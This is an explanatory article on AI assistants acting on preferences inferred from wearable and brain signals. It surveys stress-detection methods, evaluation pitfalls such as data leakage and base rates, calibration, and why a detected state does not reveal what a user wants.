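# Acting on preferences inferred from physiological signals instead of asking the user

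## What it means to act on a bodily signal

Some computer systems use measurements of a person's body to estimate what the person wants, then act on the estimate without asking. The measurements come from devices such as watches, cameras, earphones and headsets. Researchers have worked on parts of the problem since the 1990s, under the names affective computing, physiological computing and passive brain–computer interfaces. Such a system could now do more with its estimate, because AI assistants can operate other software. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of systems that act before a user's request, argues that deciding "when, how, and whether systems should act on behalf of users" is a harder research challenge than improving prediction.

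Suppose someone is sitting at home in the evening, wearing a wristband that measures heart rate and sweating. Within two minutes, their heart speeds up and they sweat more, and software on their phone classifies the pattern as stress. Then the phone rings. The wearer hasn't asked for anything, but an AI assistant with access to the lights and the phone can dim the lights, decline the call, ask the wearer what would help, or do nothing.

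### From signal to correction

Dimming the lights in response to sweat on the wrist involves six steps. The wristband records a signal. Software uses the signal to estimate a state, here stress. It then uses the state to estimate a preference, meaning what the wearer would want done about the stress. This estimate is called an inferred preference because the wearer did not state it. The assistant decides whether to do anything, and if so, it acts. The last step is correction, in which the wearer either overrides the action, by turning the lights back up or returning the call, or lets it stand. The assistant may learn from either response. An error can enter at any step, and doing a later step well does not fix an earlier mistake.

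Errors can begin at the sensor. Birkenmaier, Kanuganti and Stork (2026), in *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection*, point out that heat and humidity change the skin's conductance even without stress, and that an electrode slipping on the skin can produce a jump shaped just like a real sweat response. Their software first flagged 1,841 suspicious jumps in laboratory recordings, then reclassified 1,323 of them as genuine after comparing the timing of each with that of a normal response. A filter strict enough to remove every false jump would also have removed much of the real signal.

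A system can infer the wrong mental state even from a clean signal. According to *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*, sweating is sensitive to stress but not specific to it, because hard exercise and other mental processes also affect it. The wearer may have just run up the stairs or be watching a close match. In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures*, Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade (2016) call the step from body to mind the "psychophysiological inference" and say the measure must respond when the mental state changes but not respond to other mental states. They argue that a weak inference harms the whole system.

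Even if the wearer is stressed, stress alone does not show whether they want to answer a call. The caller may be the cause of the stress, or may be the hospital with the test result that would end it.

An assistant that correctly infers a preference must still decide what to do now. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an assistant that simultaneously notices an urgent warning from a workplace system, a stream of messages from relatives about an event at school, and a health alert set off because the user has been still for hours. The work warning should come first. If the messages were about a child on the way to hospital, they should come first instead. Ferreira calls the choice between acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining the activation problem. An assistant can choose wrongly even when it has perceived everything correctly.

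The action may also be clumsy. Most of the real-time adaptive systems in the review *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* switch between only two levels, and only four make graded changes. In one study, the adaptation did not improve the experience and participants reported more negative effects. The review suggests that this may be because crude switching disrupts more than it helps. One negative result is weak evidence for a general rule, but a room that dims suddenly could startle the person it was meant to calm.

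The wearer can correct the assistant only if they notice what it did. They will easily notice dimmed lights, but they may not learn about a declined call until the caller complains. In the meantime, the assistant may count their silence as approval.

### What the sensors measure

A physiological signal is a measurement of something in the body that the person mostly does not control. A behavioural signal is something the person does, such as pausing or glancing, without meaning it as an instruction. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos et al., 2026) reviews the main physiological signals.

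Heart rate is the number of heartbeats per minute. Hospitals and laboratories usually measure it with electrocardiography, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the trunk. Wearables often use photoplethysmography, in which an optical sensor detects the change in blood volume with each beat. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between beats. One common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for effort, tends to raise heart rate and lower variability, while the parasympathetic system, which calms the body, tends to do the opposite.

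Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. A device measures it by applying a small constant voltage across two electrodes and recording the current. The recording has a slowly changing baseline and brief peaks that follow an event by one to five seconds. Only the sympathetic nervous system drives these sweat glands, so EDA is a fairly direct sign of arousal, or how activated a person is. It doesn't show valence, which is whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, because both delight and dread can make people sweat.

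Eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye and follow its reflection with a camera. They record pupil size and gaze, which consists of fixations on a point and quick jumps (saccades) between points. The pupil widens with mental and emotional arousal, but according to *Generative-augmented multimodal neuroaffective decoding for product evaluation*, it also changes with brightness, gaze position, blinks and the properties of the display. An assistant that dimmed the lights in response to someone's pupil size would therefore change the pupil size it was measuring.

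Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the voltage changes that large groups of neurons in the brain's outer layer produce together. Analysts commonly divide the recording by frequency. Theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) increase with drowsiness, alpha waves (8 to 12) are strongest in relaxed wakefulness, and beta waves (12 to 30) go with alertness. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a slower optical method, shines light through the skull to estimate changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five or six seconds after a brief stimulus.

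Behavioural signals need no sensor on the body. Davis and Ruotsalo (2024), in *Physiological Data*, give the example of dwell time, which is how long a user stays on a piece of content. Other examples are the pressure and path of a mouse movement. In the running example, the wearer might pick up the ringing phone, look at the name on the screen and put it down again.

### Control, monitoring and unrequested action

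The same kind of measurement can serve very different purposes, and only one of them is the subject here.

A person can use a bodily signal to give a command. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man, known as T15, who moves a computer pointer by imagining movements while implanted electrodes record from his brain. Once his system included this function, he used it for an average of 121 minutes a day. T15 intends the pointer to move, so the system is decoding an instruction, not inferring what he would like. If the pointer goes the wrong way, the system has decoded that instruction incorrectly.

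Other systems measure the body to inform someone about it. In biofeedback, which *Biofeedback in Pediatric, Adolescent, and Young Adult Cancer Care* traces to the 1960s, instruments show people their own heartbeat, breathing or brain waves so that they can learn to change them. A newer system, *VitalAgent* (2026), is an AI agent that answers questions about heart recordings and can also raise alerts unprompted. Some systems inform someone other than the person measured. *Samsung is using Galaxy smartwatches to save workers from heat-related health woes* (Vivek, 2026) describes a system that warns managers when outdoor workers may be nearing dangerous heat stress, but someone still has to decide how to respond.

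When a machine acts on an inferred preference, it changes something without the user asking. *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI* compares this to a screen that adjusts its own brightness, with the user's brain state in place of the light in the room. The comparison makes the idea sound simpler than it is, because a screen can respond to measured light without inferring what the user wants.

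*Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment that best isolates the idea. Participants wearing EEG caps watched a cursor jump between the points of a grid, one corner of which was the target, without knowing that they were steering it. Each jump evoked a brain response that varied with how far the cursor had strayed from the target's direction. A classifier calibrated for each person used these responses to label moves as right or wrong, and the software made the directions classified as right more likely. On a four-by-four grid, the cursor reached the target in 13 moves on average, compared with 27 for random movement and 10 for a simulated cursor given the target in advance. On a six-by-six grid, the figures were 23, 90 and 14.

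So a machine can infer a preference from brain activity and act on it without a command. But the task was easier because the experiment supplied the target, there was exactly one right answer, and a wrong move only meant making another move. During the wearer's evening, no target is set in advance.

### How the idea developed

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built an early working version at NASA's Langley Research Center. The worry was automation. As Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, explains, automated systems leave their operators watching passively, and passive watchers react poorly when something suddenly needs their attention. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, therefore let the operator's EEG decide who did the work. They compared several indices of engagement,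 and the best was

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{\text{beta power}}{\text{alpha power} + \text{theta power}}.$$

The system handed the task to the operator when the engagement index fell and took it back when the index rose. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, and it should keep engagement within a narrow range by switching often. Reversing the rule creates positive feedback, which should drive the system to extremes. Pope and colleagues chose the index that showed the strongest contrast between the two kinds of feedback.

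The earlier study had only six subjects, so Freeman repeated it with 36 and also tested whether people performed better. On a tracking task, the average error was about 8 per cent lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03), though performance data were available for only 18 subjects. Freeman called the gain small but significant.

Later work kept the design. Ewing and colleagues describe five stages of a "biocybernetic loop": collect data, filter it, extract a measure of the user's state, convert the measure into a trigger, and adapt the interface. Unlike the chain in the running example, this list has no step for the user's preference. The designer chooses a desirable state, engagement in NASA's case, and the loop moves the user towards it. That may be reasonable for a pilot on duty, but it is much less clear who should choose the state for someone at home.

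Over the same years, Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named the emotional side of the field affective computing. In *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Picard argued from evidence that emotion plays an essential part in perception and decision-making rather than merely disturbing reason, and concluded that computers would need to recognise it to deal intelligently with people. In an article also called *Affective Computing*, Picard (2010) recalled that people used to find the idea ludicrous.

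The term passive brain–computer interface came later, for systems in which the user responds to events without trying to control anything. Most of these systems tied one detected state directly to one machine response. Zander and colleagues proposed storing many of the user's responses with the events that evoked them to build a model of what that user wants, which would add the missing step of inferring preferences.

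### What wearables and assistants make possible in 2026

NASA's loop could switch one task between two modes. According to Ferreira, an AI agent can now read instructions, call software tools, revise its plans and continue until it judges a task complete. Sensing has also spread. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) describes glasses that continuously observe the wearer's surroundings and could infer needs from gaze and behaviour before the wearer asks for anything. The parts for the wristband example therefore exist, but joining them is a separate problem, which Lee calls the prediction-to-action gap.

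*Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a mental health support system from the University of Ottawa that combines heart rate variability, tone of voice and written text into a "digital twin", a software model of the user. When the system detects distress, it offers support before the user asks. Its developers have tried it in a study of 24 people. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) reports a longitudinal field study of stress management using another chatbot informed by wearable data. Opening a conversation is a mild form of unrequested action because the user can ignore it, whereas declining a call for the user is harder to ignore and involves someone else.

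### The case for not asking and the case for asking

Questions interrupt people, and a stressed person who has to read a prompt and choose an answer has one more thing to deal with. The prompt may also change the state that triggered it. According to Idesis and colleagues, one advantage of bodily signals over questionnaires is that recording the signals does not disturb what they measure. Giving commands also takes effort, and Zander and colleagues describe a bottleneck in which users must translate every intention into a series of small instructions that suit the machine. Many people who would welcome help do not request it. Popa notes that mental health chatbots usually wait for the user to reach out, which is hard for someone who is anxious or cannot put the trouble into words. Some people cannot answer when it matters because they are asleep or because severe paralysis prevents them from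 speaking or moving.

Those who favour asking point out that people do not choose their bodily signals. Someone who wants to keep an opinion private online can decline to click, like or comment, but Davis and Ruotsalo warn that heart data combined with browsing data could expose the opinion anyway. When a system asks instead, the person decides what to reveal. If it asks for confirmation before acting, the wearer can also supply information that no wristband can measure, such as who is calling and why. In *Adapting the System to Users Based on Implicit Data*, Spagnolli, Conti and colleagues (2017) add that a system that detects, models and decides on a person's behalf can bypass that person altogether, using data they may not know they are giving and pursuing whatever its designers defined as the person's good.

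## How accurately sensors detect stress and emotion

An assistant has to recognise stress before it can dim the lights for a stressed wearer. Published accuracies for stress detectors range from no better than guessing to 100 per cent. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers tested their models.

### From a recording to a score

Many studies use the same public dataset, WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection). *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* (Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas, 2026) describes how it was recorded. Seventeen graduate students each spent about two hours in a laboratory wearing a chest belt and a wristband, and sensor failures left 15 usable recordings. Each student read quietly for about 20 minutes and watched funny clips for about six and a half minutes. They also spent about ten minutes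 giving a speech about their own character and doing mental arithmetic in front of a panel, a standard way of causing stress.

Software then cleans the signal, removing disturbances such as the electrode slips described earlier. For electrodermal activity, it usually also separates the slow baseline from the brief peaks. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) compared three programs for this separation on five datasets. After the rescaling common in this field, one program returned a baseline of exactly zero in 60 per cent of cases. Adding a noise filter made almost no difference to the best of the three.

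Software then cuts the recording into windows, often 30 or 60 seconds long, and summarises each window in numbers called features, such as the average heart rate or the number of sweat peaks. Liu and Ning computed 116 features from electrodermal activity alone. Researchers have mostly chosen features by hand, but language models can now do some of this work. In *DeepFeature* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes features, writes the code to compute them and revises its list based on how well a classifier performed. The system had the best average score across eight health and emotion tasks, though on WESAD it did only about as well as the best existing methods.

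Each window also needs a label. WESAD labels each window by the part of the experiment it came from, so every window from the speech counts as stress, even if the student didn't feel stressed at that moment. Other datasets rely on observers. In one, a passenger rated drivers' stress on real roads and the drivers checked the ratings afterwards. Liu and colleagues asked teachers to label the emotions of 29 students with special educational needs. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the labels, which may differ from what the person felt.

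The choice of classifier matters less than one might expect. Liu and Ning found that random forests, an older method that combines the votes of many decision trees, did slightly better than neural networks that learn directly from the signal. Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the labels on data it did not see in training. They can separate the training and test data in several ways, and the score depends heavily on which they choose.

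### How tests overstate accuracy

A subject-independent test measures a model's accuracy on people whose data was not used to train it. With WESAD, researchers usually train on 14 students, test on the fifteenth and repeat this until they have tested on every student. Oliver and Dakshit (2025), in *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, used a small neural network to classify WESAD windows as neutral, stress or amusement from one signal at a time. Its accuracy on unseen students ranged from 55 per cent with skin temperature to 83 per cent with the heart's electrical activity, and was 75 per cent with electrodermal activity. When the training and test sets contained different windows from the same students, accuracy was between 99.7 and 99.95 per cent for every signal.

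Even the lower figures may overstate how well the network detected stress. About half of the windows are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would do nearly as well as the network did with skin temperature. The network scored between 75 and 80 per cent with the accelerometer, which measures only movement. Students probably move differently when they address a panel than when they read, so the network may partly have recognised the task. Oliver and Dakshit suggest that the accelerometer captures movement and context more than stress.

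Oliver and Dakshit warn that their comparison cannot separate knowledge of a person's physiology from effects of the recording session, because WESAD contains only one session per person. The jump to over 99 per cent could therefore reflect either. Their windows were also only one second long, and neighbouring seconds resemble each other. Someone who wears a wristband for months supplies plenty of personal data, but WESAD cannot be used to test whether a model trained on one day's data works for the same person on another day.

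Overlapping windows make the problem worse. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas used published features from WESAD and from SWELL-KW, a dataset of people doing office work normally, under time pressure, or while interrupted by e-mails. The heart features were computed over a five-minute window that moved forward one heartbeat at a time, so consecutive windows shared more than 99 per cent of their data. If researchers divide such windows at random, nearly every test window has a near-copy in the training set.

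Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas kept the model and features fixed and changed only how they divided the data between training and testing. They scored each version by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a class's windows that the model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. When the model used a single type of signal, letting the same people or adjacent windows appear in both training and test data raised the score by 27 to 61 points out of 100. On the driving data, models performed at chance on unseen drivers, but tree-based models scored between 90 and 98 when overlapping windows appeared in both sets. SWELL-KW's creators had already seen this effect in their own data. Their accuracy fell from 90.0 per cent to 58.9 per cent when they tested on an unseen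 participant, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 61.8 per cent.

Overlap between windows does not inflate scores in this way when all of a person's windows are in either the training set or the test set. Liu and Ning cite a WESAD study that tested classifiers on people excluded from training. In that study, reducing the overlap raised every classifier's score by more than 11 points, perhaps because near-identical training examples had added little.

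A third source of inflation can survive even when researchers keep people apart. Some people sweat far more than others, so software usually rescales each measurement $x$ by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The mean and standard deviation used for normalization can come from the training subjects or from the person being tested. When they come from the person being tested, researchers often calculate them from the whole recording, including data from after the moment being classified. A system that uses wristband data to dim the lights at nine o'clock would not yet have data from the rest of the evening.

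Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, varied this choice while keeping test subjects' labels out of training. On wrist recordings from WESAD, a network scored a macro-F1 of 0.50 when the mean and standard deviation came from other people and 0.68 when they came from the test subject's whole recording. A second dataset, with 26 people, showed no clear rise, so the size of the effect depends on the data. Chai and colleagues object that readers can't tell which method a study used. Of 50 published WESAD studies whose methods they read, only five said where these statistics came from. They don't call either method wrong, since a device could reasonably spend some time learning a new user's normal range.

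Tognotti, Otesteanu and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower version of the same mistake in *Baseline normalization choices inflate classification performance in wearable health monitoring*. They used recordings of 52 people with a fear of spiders, who watched one-minute spider clips and then rested for five minutes. Classifiers had to tell fear from rest, and the test used the last three minutes of the rest period. When the researchers rescaled the data using all five minutes of rest, the four best classifiers had success rates, averaged across fear and rest, of 89 to 93 per cent. When they used only the first two minutes, which were not in the test, the range was 77 to 85 per cent.

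The overlap is a likelier explanation for the difference than the shorter length of the two-minute baseline, which could also have made it less reliable. Rescaling by later spider clips, which were also outside the test, gave about the same result as rescaling by the two minutes of rest. To use the five-minute version in practice, a device would have to identify restful minutes in advance, which is the task it is meant to perform. In the same study, faster detection was less accurate. With the two-minute baseline, average accuracy across all nine classifiers fell from 78 per cent with 60-second windows to 72 per cent with 10-second ones.

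### New people and new settings

Liu and Ning's survey covers 22 studies that detected stress from electrodermal activity alone. Reported accuracies on the WESAD dataset range from 65.9 to 98.6 per cent, but the lowest is for a compact network that separated three classes and the highest is for a model that separated only two. Liu and Ning count information leaks in four of the 22 studies, although their text describes five. These include the study that reported 98.6 per cent, whose researchers set the scaling and tuned the model on the complete dataset before holding out any participants for testing. Another team used the test data's labels in deriving its features and reported 100 per cent.

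Since these numbers cannot be compared, Liu and Ning ran their own subject-independent tests on 95 people from five datasets. They scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. WESAD, the field's most popular benchmark, was much the easiest dataset. Random forests scored 0.74 on it and between 0.32 and 0.42 on the other four, for an average of 0.44 across all five.

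Results fell again when the model was trained in a different setting. A random forest trained on the four other datasets scored 0.20 on WESAD. A model trained on people doing a memory task detected 95 per cent of the stress in WESAD, but only because it labelled nearly everything as stress, and it recognised about 3 per cent of the calm windows. Further training can recover some of the loss. A neural network trained on four datasets averaged 0.22 on the fifth, and 0.41 after further training on labelled recordings of other people in that dataset, which was about as good as training there from the start. The wristband's new setting is the wearer's home, where there are no labelled recordings yet to use for further training.

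Detectors are also better at recognising stress than at identifying its cause. Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas combined heart and skin signals and averaged them over whole blocks of the SWELL-KW experiment. Their model correctly identified 90 per cent of the normal working blocks but misclassified 54 per cent of the time-pressure blocks as blocks with interruptions.

### Sensed stress and felt stress

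All of these tests used labels from an experimenter or observer. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) instead compared a watch's stress score with the wearers' own ratings in daily life. They gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin VivoSmart 4 watch for 85 days. Four times a day, they sent surveys to the students' phones asking them to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100 based on heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. The researchers averaged this score over the half hour around each survey. Their stress analysis included 730 people.

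They wanted to know whether the watch's score rose when a person felt more stressed than that person usually did. Comparing people with each other would not answer this, because a generally tense student might simply have a faster heart. They therefore fitted the model

$$y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i) + \beta_2\bar{x}_i + \beta_3 d_{it} + u_{0i} + u_{1i}(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i) + e_{it}.$$

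Here $y_{it}$ is the watch's score for person $i$ at time $t$, $x_{it}$ is the person's answer, $\bar{x}_i$ is their average answer and $d_{it}$ is the time of day. The terms $u_{0i}$ and $u_{1i}$ give each person their own starting level and their own link between answer and score, and $e_{it}$ is the remaining error. The main number of interest is $\beta_1$, the average link between answer and score within a person.

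When students rated their stress one point higher than usual, the watch's stress score was 0.49 points higher on its 100-point scale. A rise of one standard deviation in felt stress went with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch's score. Time of day made a much larger difference, with scores 19 to 23 points higher at the later surveys than in the morning. The association also differed between students. For a substantial number it was negative, so their scores tended to be lower when they felt more stressed. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 time windows, which lasted from 15 minutes to four hours and fell before, around or after the survey. The estimated increase per point of self-rated stress stayed between 0.17 and 0.67 points.

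The other two measures matched students' answers better. For tiredness, the researchers compared the answers with the watch's "body battery", a score of remaining energy, and found a standardized association of −0.082. The sign is negative because a tired person should have a low score. For sleep, the association was 0.26. When students rated their sleep one point better than usual, the watch had recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep.

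The stress result may not generalise well. It concerns one older watch, whose manufacturer has not published the stress algorithm in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. The watch's score doesn't use sweating, so the study doesn't directly test wristbands that measure electrodermal activity. The distribution of scores also looked odd, with about 57 per cent in the "no stress" range and many at 25, the highest value in that range. Siepe and colleagues speculate that this may keep the watch from telling people too often that they are stressed. The study compared these scores with students' answers to a single question, and most of the answers were low, which left little variation for any sensor to match.

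A defender of sensors can also object that self-report is not ground truth, because people misremember, hurry through surveys and mean different things by "stressed". For some quantities, sensors are clearly more accurate. For example, a laboratory recording of brain waves is a better measure of how long someone slept than the person's own estimate.

Careless answers could not easily explain such a weak association, though. Random error multiplies the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of variation that is not error. If only a quarter of the variation in each of the answers and the watch's scores were genuine, the true association would be 0.026 divided by 0.25, or about 0.10, which is still weak. The sleep question was also a single item on the same scale, yet its association was ten times as large.

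The more likely explanation is that the question and the sensor measure different things. Siepe and colleagues call this a "semantic gap" and point to a study in which the same model of watch showed raised stress after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. Their bodies were responding to something a doctor might want to know about, so Siepe and colleagues say the watch's score may still be useful for predicting health. But if an assistant is meant to relieve stress, dimming the lights for someone who feels fine doesn't help them. For that purpose, a person's own answer, though imperfect, is closer to what matters.

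### Why arousal does not identify an emotion

Siepe and colleagues also suggest that the watch may have picked up excitement, which speeds up the heart as stress does. Whether more or better sensors could tell such states apart depends on which side is right in an old dispute about emotion. One side holds that each emotion has a characteristic pattern in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the fingerprints hypothesis. On this view, individual cases of anger may vary, but their pattern is distinctive enough to identify them.

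In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 studies in which researchers provoked emotions in a laboratory and measured autonomic responses. They compared the view that each emotion has its own bodily fingerprint with the theory of constructed emotion, on which "anger" covers a varied population of cases that need not share any bodily pattern. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a co-author, counts four such meta-analyses, covering hundreds of experiments, that found no consistent and specific fingerprints. In *Variation is the norm*, Barrett explains that this means the same kind of emotion involves different responses on different occasions, even in one person. It doesn't mean that emotions are an illusion or that bodily responses are random.

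Some evidence does support emotion-specific patterns. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* reports that psychologist Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies found that anger tended to have consistent effects on the body, raising heart rate and lowering heart rate variability. But a detector also needs a response specific to one emotion, and neither a racing heart nor sweating is. In *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?*, Quigley and Barrett (2014) found minimal evidence across studies that autonomic responses are either consistent or specific.

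Most studies compare a person's average heart rate during a film with their average before it. Some researchers think this hides the patterns, because an emotion may last only seconds. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (Pasquini, Noohi and colleagues, 2022) therefore analysed eight bodily measures second by second in 45 healthy older adults as they watched clips of about 90 seconds meant to evoke awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. An algorithm given no information about the emotions grouped the recordings into five bodily states, which lasted several seconds on average and helped distinguish the clips.

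That is a fair reply to the meta-analyses, since averaging over a whole film could hide short responses. But it offers little evidence yet that a wristband could tell emotions apart. Pasquini and colleagues used one clip per emotion, so their five states may correspond to these particular films rather than to the emotions in general. The disgust clip, for instance, showed someone removing ear wax. The participants also sat still and wore sensors on their chests and fingers instead of a consumer device.

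Classifiers said to recognise emotions have a similar problem. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that researchers choose the emotion categories first, then pick films or music meant to separate them as clearly as possible. A classifier can succeed on such material without learning a pattern that also covers anger or fear in everyday life.

*Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* (2023) describes the link between feelings and autonomic responses as a matter of "fierce debate". Even if the link's defenders are right, nobody has shown that heart rate and sweating at the wrist can identify a particular emotion in daily life. An assistant can infer from those two signals with some confidence that its wearer is aroused, but it also needs information about the situation to call the arousal stress.

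### How often an alert is right

A detector that is accurate in the laboratory can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert at home, because stress is rarer there. Take some illustrative figures. Suppose that the wearer is stressed 10 per cent of the time. The wristband detects 80 per cent of stressed moments (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 80 per cent of calm ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are stressful and 80 of these trigger an alert. The other 900 are calm, and 20 per cent of them, or 180, trigger an alert as well. Only 80 of the 260 alerts are right. In the form of Bayes' rule,

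$$P(\text{stress}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx 0.31.$$

In a balanced laboratory test, where stress is present half of the time, the same detector would be right in 400 of 500 alerts, or 80 per cent. Stress made up between 22 and 67 per cent of the windows in the five datasets that Liu and Ning used, and more than half in three of them.

If the wristband checked every five minutes for 16 waking hours, these figures would mean about 15 correct alerts and 35 false ones every day. The detector's overall accuracy of about 80 per cent is misleading, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The detector is still informative, since the probability of stress rises from 10 to 31 per cent when there is an alert and falls to about 3 per cent when there is none. For four out of five alerts to be right at the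 same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 80 to nearly 98 per cent.

An assistant could allow for all this if its detector reported an honest probability instead of a bare alert. That requires calibration: of all the moments to which the detector assigns a 70 per cent probability of stress, about 70 per cent should turn out to be stressful. Researchers often measure the failure by sorting predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities and averaging the gap between the stated and actual rates:

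$$\text{expected calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{actual rate}_b-\text{stated probability}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Papamentzelopoulos and Nikoletseas found that mixing people's data spoils calibration as well as accuracy. Developers usually correct a model's probabilities after training, using data set aside for this. On the SWELL-KW heart data, a standard tree-based model had a calibration error of 25.6 per cent when the set-aside data came from people the model had already learned from, and 5.4 per cent when it came from other people.

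Temperature scaling shows the reason most clearly. This correction divides the model's internal scores by a number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The model was nearly always right on familiar people, so the best temperature appeared to be very low, and in 36 of 60 runs it hit 0.05, the minimum the researchers allowed. These low temperatures made an already overconfident model more confident. On unfamiliar people, the best temperature was never below 2.81.

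Such errors can leave a system without a usable threshold for acting. To catch 90 per cent of stress in the SWELL-KW data, the badly calibrated model needed a threshold of almost zero, where it raised false alerts on up to 100 per cent of the calm windows. Better recognition alone doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Chai and colleagues, rescaling each person's data by that person's own recording left an improved network's average calibration error almost unchanged, at about 20 per cent.

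Even after a detector is calibrated on unfamiliar laboratory subjects, its probabilities will still reflect how common stress was in the laboratory. To correct them for one wearer, the developers need to know how often that person is stressed and which alerts were right. For felt stress, the obvious way to find out is to ask the wearer, at least for a few weeks. Some answers will still be missing. The typical student in the Garmin study missed about a third of the surveys.

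## Why a detected state is not yet a preference

Even a perfect stress detector would not show whether the user wants the lights dimmed. Someone stressed by a deadline may want quiet, company, or to be left alone to finish, and may want something else the next evening. An assistant that concludes from a user's stress that they want dimmer lights is making a second inference, for which a wristband provides little evidence.

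### Combining the two inferences

The probability that the wearer wants a particular action, given the signal, is

$$P(\text{want}\mid\text{signal})=\sum_{s}P(\text{want}\mid s)\,P(s\mid\text{signal}),$$

where $s$ runs over the states the wearer might be in. A calibrated detector provides $P(s\mid\text{signal})$. The other factor, $P(\text{want}\mid s)$, is the share of moments in that state when the wearer would welcome the action.

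Suppose the wearer would welcome dimmer lights in 60 per cent of stressed moments and 10 per cent of other moments. After an alert from the illustrative detector described earlier, the chance of stress is about 31 per cent, so

$$P(\text{want}\mid\text{alert})\approx 0.6\times0.31+0.1\times0.69\approx0.25.$$

With no sensor, the chance of stress is 10 per cent, and the same sum gives a 15 per cent chance that the wearer wants the lights dimmed. The alert is informative, but if the assistant dimmed the lights at every alert, the wearer would not want it about three times out of four. A perfect detector would raise the chance that the wearer wants it to only 60 per cent. To do better, the assistant would have to know more about the person or the situation, such as whether the wearer is reading.

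Developers need different data to estimate each of the two factors. For $P(s\mid\text{signal})$, they need recordings labelled with the wearer's state, and they need to know how common each state is in daily life. For $P(\text{want}\mid s)$, they need people's answers about what they want when stressed, collected separately for each action, because someone who welcomes dimmer lights in 60 per cent of stressed moments might want calls declined in only 20 per cent. More heart recordings would not improve this second estimate, because they don't record what anyone wanted.

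The formula also assumes that once the state is known, the signal carries no further information about the preference, which can easily be false. Suppose most false alerts occur while the wearer is exercising and needs to see, so they would welcome dimmer lights in only 2 per cent of those moments. The chance that they want dimmer lights after an alert then falls from 25 to 20 per cent, although the detector is as accurate as before. Developers can reduce this error by estimating both factors separately for different situations, but they then need wearers' answers from each situation.

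People make a similar inference when they read each other's faces. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes "reverse appraisal", in which an observer reasons backwards from someone's emotion $e$ and an outcome $o$ to that person's beliefs $b$ and desires $d$:

$$P(b,d\mid e,o)\propto P(e\mid b,d,o)\,P(b,d).$$

An observer who sees only an expression can sum over the possible emotions behind it, as the earlier formula sums over states, but must also know the outcome to infer a preference. For example, an observer can tell from a football fan's groan which team the fan supports only by knowing which team has just scored. A wristband measures the fan's reaction but not the event that caused it.

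### Decoding preferences from the brain

Some researchers skip the intermediate state and train a model to predict preferences directly. In *Contradicted by the Brain*, Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022) recorded EEG from 31 people as they looked at 240 unfamiliar, computer-generated faces. The faces appeared two per second, and each participant saw every face six times. Participants counted the faces they found attractive and, after every 60 faces, picked out the attractive ones from a set of thumbnails. The researchers graded each face from 0 to 3 according to how often the participant had picked it.

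They then trained a separate classifier for each participant to predict the grade from the brain's response to a single viewing. The classifiers beat chance for 28 of the 31 participants. They were scored by AUC, roughly the probability that a classifier ranks a preferred item above a less preferred one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC is 0.70 in the paper's text but 0.66 in a figure caption. The 0.66 value fits better with the subgroup averages, which are 0.70 for participants who preferred women and 0.64 for those who preferred men.

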